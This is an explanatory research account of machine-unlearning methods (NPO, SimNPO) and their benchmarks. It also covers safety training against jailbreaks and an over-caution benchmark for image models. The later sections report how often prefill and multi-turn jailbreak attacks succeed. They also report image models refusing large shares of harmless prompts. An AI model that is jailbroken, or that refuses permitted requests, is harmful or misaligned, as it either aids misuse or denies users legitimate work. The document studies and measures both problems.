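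To explain why four examples can be enough, the team analysed a transformer with one attention layer and one head. The value matrix and the output matrix determine what the head passes on. Theorists often replace them with their product, since this doesn't change which functions the model can represent. Huang and colleagues trained both versions on 80 people in 20 groups, giving the second fact for one person in each group. Both versions fitted the training data perfectly, but only the one with separate matrices got the second fact right for the remaining people.

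The difference arises because many solutions fit the training data perfectly, and gradient descent favours a different one in each case. With a merged matrix, it favours the fit with the smallest sum of squared entries. Nothing in training requires the entries that link the remaining people to their second fact, so they stay at zero. With separate matrices, it favours a small nuclear norm, a measure that is low when a few shared patterns account for the whole matrix. Reusing one pattern for everyone in a group gives a lower nuclear norm than storing each person separately, so when the model learns a person's first fact, it also learns the second.

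The team measured this by the margin, the lead of the correct answer's score over any wrong one, scaled so that it is at least 1 on the training data. For people whose second fact was missing from training, they proved that

margin ≥ the smaller of 1 and √(people with both facts / people with only the first)

With 4 and 16 people per group, as in the language model experiment, the bound is √(4/16) = 0.5. It stays above zero even if only one person per group has both facts, and it is the same whether the link between the facts is real or accidental. With the merged matrix, the margin over the other possible second facts is zero.

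A proof that suitable parameters exist could not have shown this, because the two versions can represent exactly the same functions and differ only in the solution that training finds. The result for separate matrices assumes that the head always gives the person and the relation equal attention. Huang and colleagues left to future work both training that also changes the attention and transformers with more layers.

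## Work with Ruiqi Zhang and Licong Lin: making language models forget

A language model can learn things in training that its makers later want to remove. In 2024 Mei worked on this problem with Yu Bai and two Berkeley researchers, Ruiqi Zhang and Licong Lin. Zhang had worked with Peter Bartlett on the 2023 proof about training a single attention layer. Lin, first author of the paper on transformers that imitate expert decisions, was a statistics doctoral student advised by Mei and Bartlett. The four designed negative preference optimization (NPO), a method that other researchers still used as a standard comparison in 2026.

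### Why not simply retrain?

Language models memorise some of the text they train on, so they may output someone's social security number or pages of a Harry Potter novel. A model that knows enough biology may also help a user overcome an obstacle to making a weapon. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) gave these three risks as reasons for removing material from a trained model. They also cited privacy laws in the European Union and California that require companies to delete personal data on request.

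The reliable way to comply is to remove the material from the training data and train a new model from scratch, but this is too expensive to repeat for every request. Unlearning is a cheaper substitute, in which engineers train the existing model a little further. The aim is for the model to behave as if it had never been trained on the chosen data, called the forget set, while still performing well on the rest, called the retain set.

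The standard is therefore the model that retraining would have produced. A model that answers "I don't know" to every question about a person doesn't reveal the information but fails this standard, because a model trained without the person's name will usually make up an answer.

### Why gradient ascent ruins the model

The obvious idea is to run training in reverse. Write π(y|x) for the probability the model gives to answer y after question x. Ordinary training raises the logarithm of this probability, and gradient ascent lowers it on the forget set by minimising

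L(GA) = average of log π(y|x) over the forget set

This loss causes trouble because a logarithm has no lower bound. Cutting an answer's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the loss exactly as much as cutting it from certainty to one in a thousand, even though the model was already very unlikely to give that answer. Zhang and colleagues showed that in a simple classifier, an example keeps changing the parameters as strongly as before even after the classifier has stopped predicting its label.

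The same parameters also hold everything else the model has learned. In the team's tests on a language model, general ability soon fell to zero and the output turned to gibberish. For a few steps the model grew more similar to a retrained one, but then that similarity declined too. The team called this catastrophic collapse. Engineers can try to stop before it happens, but the right moment varied from case to case, and the team found no pattern.

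### Half of a preference loss

The remedy came from preference training, which makes a model's answers more like the ones people prefer. In a popular version, direct preference optimization (DPO), people compare two answers to the same question. Let r be the probability that the model now gives an answer, divided by the probability that the reference model (the model before this training) gave it. For each pair, DPO minimises

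−(1/β) × log s(β log r₁ − β log r₂)

where r₁ belongs to the preferred answer, r₂ to the dispreferred one, and s(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The constant β controls how quickly the training loses interest in a pair whose answers are already far apart.

A forget set contains only answers the model should stop giving, so there is nothing to put in the preferred slot. The team dropped that term and doubled what was left:

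L(NPO) = average of −(2/β) × log s(−β log r) = average of (2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

This loss cannot fall below zero. Without the 1 inside the logarithm it would be gradient ascent again, apart from constants. The 1 matters because of what it does to the gradient, which is the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied, for each example, by the weight

2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start, r = 1 and the weight is 1, so the first step is gradient ascent. The weight then falls as the answer becomes less likely. With β = 0.1, a common setting in preference training, the weight is about 0.24 at r = e⁻²⁰ and about 0.01 at r = e⁻⁵⁰.

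Those ratios are so small because the probability of a text is a product over all its tokens. For an answer of 50 tokens, r = e⁻²⁰ means each token is on average about two-thirds as likely as before, and r = e⁻⁵⁰ a little over one-third. The push is therefore almost gone while the change per token is still moderate. A smaller β makes the push last longer, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

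Zhang and colleagues proved that the model moves away from its starting point exponentially more slowly under NPO than under gradient ascent. After t steps, the distance is proportional to t under gradient ascent but grows like log t under NPO. Taking ten times as many steps with NPO therefore adds only a roughly fixed amount to the distance.

The theorem covers two-class logistic regression and assumes that there are no more forget examples than parameters and that the inputs are bounded in size and nearly at right angles to one another. Forgetting one example then hardly affects the others, which is a strong assumption for texts that share a vocabulary and often a subject. The distance is measured by the model's scores on the forget set, so the theorem gives no direct guarantee about the retain set. It explains why NPO should be gentler, but experiments are needed to show whether it is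 gentle enough.

The first experiment used a random features model, a type Mei had studied in his doctoral work, with 128 fixed features, 200 examples to forget and 1,000 to keep. Retraining such a small model is easy, so the team could measure the distance to the retrained model directly. Gradient ascent came close to the retrained model on the forget set, but then moved further and further from it on the retain set. NPO with an added term for good performance on the retain set gave the best trade-off between the two sets.

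### Two hundred authors who never existed

For language models, the team used TOFU, a benchmark that Pratyush Maini and colleagues had published earlier in 2024. It contains 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each, all written by GPT-4. Because the authors are fictitious, a model can learn about them only from the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat on all 200, then tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them (1%, 5% or 10%). For comparison, they also trained a model without those authors.

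TOFU has two main scores. Model utility, from 0 to 1, combines nine measures of how well the model still answers questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors and the wider world. Forget quality compares the unlearned model with the retrained one. For each forgotten fact, the evaluators divide the average probability of five wrong answers by that of a correct one, adjusting for length. A statistical test compares the distribution of these ratios in the two models, and its p-value is the score. The team counted anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. This threshold is lenient, because finding no difference on one measure does not prove that the models are alike.

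At 1%, some of the older methods also cleared it, though gradient ascent peaked at its sixth step and then collapsed. At 5%, only versions of NPO did. At 10%, NPO with the retain term was the only method that forgot meaningfully and kept most of the model's utility. (The comparison shows each method at its best moment, which flatters the unstable ones.)

Surprisingly, in the 10% task, raising the retain term's weight from 0 to 2 improved forgetting as well as utility, but raising it further to 5 made forgetting worse. The team guesses that the retain term preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model produces fluent sentences with the wrong details, as a retrained model does. Methods that taught the model to say it didn't know often made it respond that way to common-sense questions too.

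The team then tested much larger forgetting tasks than the benchmark's designers had. NPO with the retain term was the only method to pass at 20% and 30%. At 50%, or 100 authors, it initially failed with a forget quality of about 0.001, which was still far better than the alternatives. After the team raised the weight of the retain term to 5, it passed with utility above 0.55, and with a weight of 12 it did the same at 90%. The evidence for these larger tasks is a little weaker, because the team measured forgetting only on the 20 authors in the standard 10% task and assumed they represented the rest.

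TOFU is also an easy test for unlearning methods in general, because each author belongs wholly to either the forget set or the retain set. A real request might cover a politician's home address but not their voting record. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, found that removing a single fact is much harder when the model learned it from a passage that also contains facts to keep. They tested gradient ascent and another older method, so it is unclear how much this problem affects NPO.

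### A flaw in NPO, and a simpler loss

Mei, Lin and Zhang soon helped to find a weakness in their own method, NPO, in a collaboration led from Michigan State University. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) traced the weakness to the reference model. NPO measures progress by how far an answer's probability has fallen from its starting value. Suppose the model has memorised one answer almost perfectly and barely knows another. When both have become e²⁰ times less likely, NPO gives them the same weight, although the first may still be recoverable and the second may not have needed unlearning.

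The team tested this by training a model on only half of a 5% forget set and then unlearning both halves. NPO's forget quality was 0.47 on the half the model had never seen and 0.00 on the half it had memorised and needed to forget. Answer length had a similar but milder effect, with forget quality of 0.81 on the longer half of the answers and 0.58 on the shorter half. Another problem is that NPO behaves like gradient ascent at the start of unlearning, when every weight is 1, and can do much of its damage before the weights fall.

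Their remedy, SimNPO, drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token instead. For an answer of |y| tokens, let p be the geometric mean of its token probabilities, that is, π(y|x) to the power 1/|y|. The loss and the weight on each gradient become

L(SimNPO) = average of (2/β) × log(1 + p^β)

weight = (1/|y|) × 2p^β / (1 + p^β)

With β = 2.5, if the model predicts the tokens of one answer with probability 0.9 and those of another answer of equal length with probability 0.3, SimNPO gives the first about nine times the weight of the second from the first step. NPO would start both at a weight of 1. In the test with the half-memorised forget set, SimNPO scored 0.70 on each half and kept more of the model's utility.

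*Simplicity Prevails* appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, in 2025. Its comparisons extend beyond TOFU to real news articles and the Harry Potter books, and to questions about dangerous biology:

| Test | Before unlearning | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU 5%: forget quality | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| TOFU 5%: utility | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| TOFU 10%: forget quality | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
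| TOFU 10%: utility | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| News: knowledge of articles to forget | 62.9 | 56.9 | 44.8 |
| News: knowledge to keep | 54.3 | 37.6 | 39.7 |
| Harry Potter: knowledge to keep | 67.0 | 23.7 | 48.3 |
| Hazardous biology: correct answers | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| General knowledge exam: correct answers | 59% | 44% | 48% |

SimNPO does at least as well in every row, but its gains on TOFU look better than those elsewhere. On the news articles, it left more of the unwanted knowledge in place than retraining would have (44.8 against 33.3) and still lost over a quarter of what the model should have kept. On Harry Potter, it removed too much, bringing knowledge of the forgotten material down to zero, while a model retrained without that material still scored 28.9.

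The loss of general ability was clearest on the biology test, where both methods brought the model down to roughly the level of guessing on hazardous questions but lowered its general exam score by 11 to 15 points. RMU, a rival method that scrambles the model's internal activations on dangerous text and changes only three layers, lowered the general score by just two points, but the model still answered 32% of the hazardous questions correctly. Fan and colleagues conceded that any method that works by driving a model away from its trained state will reduce its utility to some degree.

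### Comparisons in 2026, and whether the knowledge is gone

NPO has remained competitive. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, tested it on TOFU with two newer Llama models of one and three billion parameters, and combined forgetting, privacy and utility into one score. Retraining scored between 0.72 and 0.74. When the models had to forget 10% of the authors, NPO scored 0.69 on the smaller model and 0.72 on the larger. Gradient ascent with a retain term scored 0.57 and 0.38, and RMU scored 0.69 and 0.70.

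At 5% NPO did worse, with 0.54 and 0.61 against RMU's 0.65 and 0.72. Much of that gap came from the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Those figures are for AdamW, the usual choice. With another existing optimizer, Sophia, NPO rose to 0.66 and 0.71, and the best of the optimizers Choi and colleagues proposed, which adjust each weight matrix as a whole, added another 0.01. With a better optimizer, the loss that Mei and his colleagues proposed in 2024 can thus come close to retraining on this benchmark.

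A model can score well on unlearning tests and still retain the knowledge. When Fan and colleagues briefly trained unlearned models on a fifth of the forgotten material, the models came to resemble a retrained model less, though this happened more slowly with SimNPO than with NPO. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) recovered about 50% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge from a Qwen model and 90% from a Gemma model without further training. They concluded that unlearning had mostly suppressed the facts rather than removed them. Their main unlearning method was DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred answer, so the percentages do not transfer to NPO, but several other groups have reached similar conclusions about unlearning by further training.

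How much this matters depends on the purpose. Suppression may be enough for a company that runs a model on its own servers and wants it to stop reproducing the text of a novel. It is a poor substitute for removal when a person has a legal right to deletion, or when a model that anyone can download contains weapons knowledge.

### Refusing harmful requests, and only those

Lin and Mei next used NPO in a method for making models refuse dangerous requests. Mei and the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song shared senior authorship of the paper, *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025). The team started from a defect in DPO, which many developers use for safety training. DPO rewards the gap between a safe answer and a harmful one, so once the gap is wide enough, training stops making the safe answer more likely.

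Their method, DOOR, separates the two goals. Ordinary training keeps raising the probability of a refusal, while NPO lowers the probability of the harmful answer. Some refusal examples start with part of a harmful answer, so the model learns to stop partway and refuse. A refined version, W-DOOR, puts extra weight on words that turn an answer towards refusal, such as "cannot".

On Llama-3-8B, attacks that write the start of the harmful answer for the model succeeded 54.7% of the time before this training. DPO cut that to 21.0%, DOOR to 5.5% and W-DOOR to 3.4%. The refusal training alone cut it to 7.1%, so NPO contributed only a small part of the improvement on this attack. Against attacks spread over several turns of conversation, W-DOOR failed 44.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the original model and 21.3% for an existing defence that alters the model's internal representations. W-DOOR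 also raised the refusal rate on a test of over-caution from 40.9% to 44.0%.

Mei and Song worked with colleagues on *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for over-caution in models that make images from text. It contains 4,600 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 1,785 harmful ones. A language model wrote the prompts and screened them for safety, and people checked a sample. The team then kept the harmless prompts that one image model tended to refuse. The benchmark therefore measures refusal rates on deliberately tricky requests, and everyday users would see far fewer refusals.

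On a subset of 1,800 harmless prompts, the web version of OpenAI's DALL-E 3 refused 51.7%, Black Forest Labs' FLUX1.1-Pro 35.9%, Google's Imagen 3 29.1% and the API version of DALL-E 3 18.5%. Stable Diffusion 3.5, which had only a simple filter on its output, refused 2.0%. It also gave a safe response (a refusal or a harmless picture) to only 19.5% of the harmful prompts, compared with 82.5% for the web version of DALL-E 3. Across models and categories, higher rates of safe responses to harmful prompts tended to accompany higher refusal rates on harmless ones (rank correlation 0.898).

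The trade-off is less rigid than the correlation suggests. The API version of DALL-E 3 refused fewer harmless prompts than Imagen 3 or FLUX. It also handled 67.4% of the harmful ones safely, compared with 57.5% for Imagen 3 and 62.2% for FLUX. Cheng and colleagues credited its filter, which uses a language model to read the request. Other filters seemed to react to the wrong cues. Two systems refused more of the harmless prompts about crime, many of them set in video games, than of the corresponding harmful ones.

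Rewording the prompts reduced refusals, but it was a poor fix because it often changed what the prompts meant. The team checked two categories by hand and found that the new wording kept the original meaning only 66% of the time for sexual content and 44% for illegal activities.
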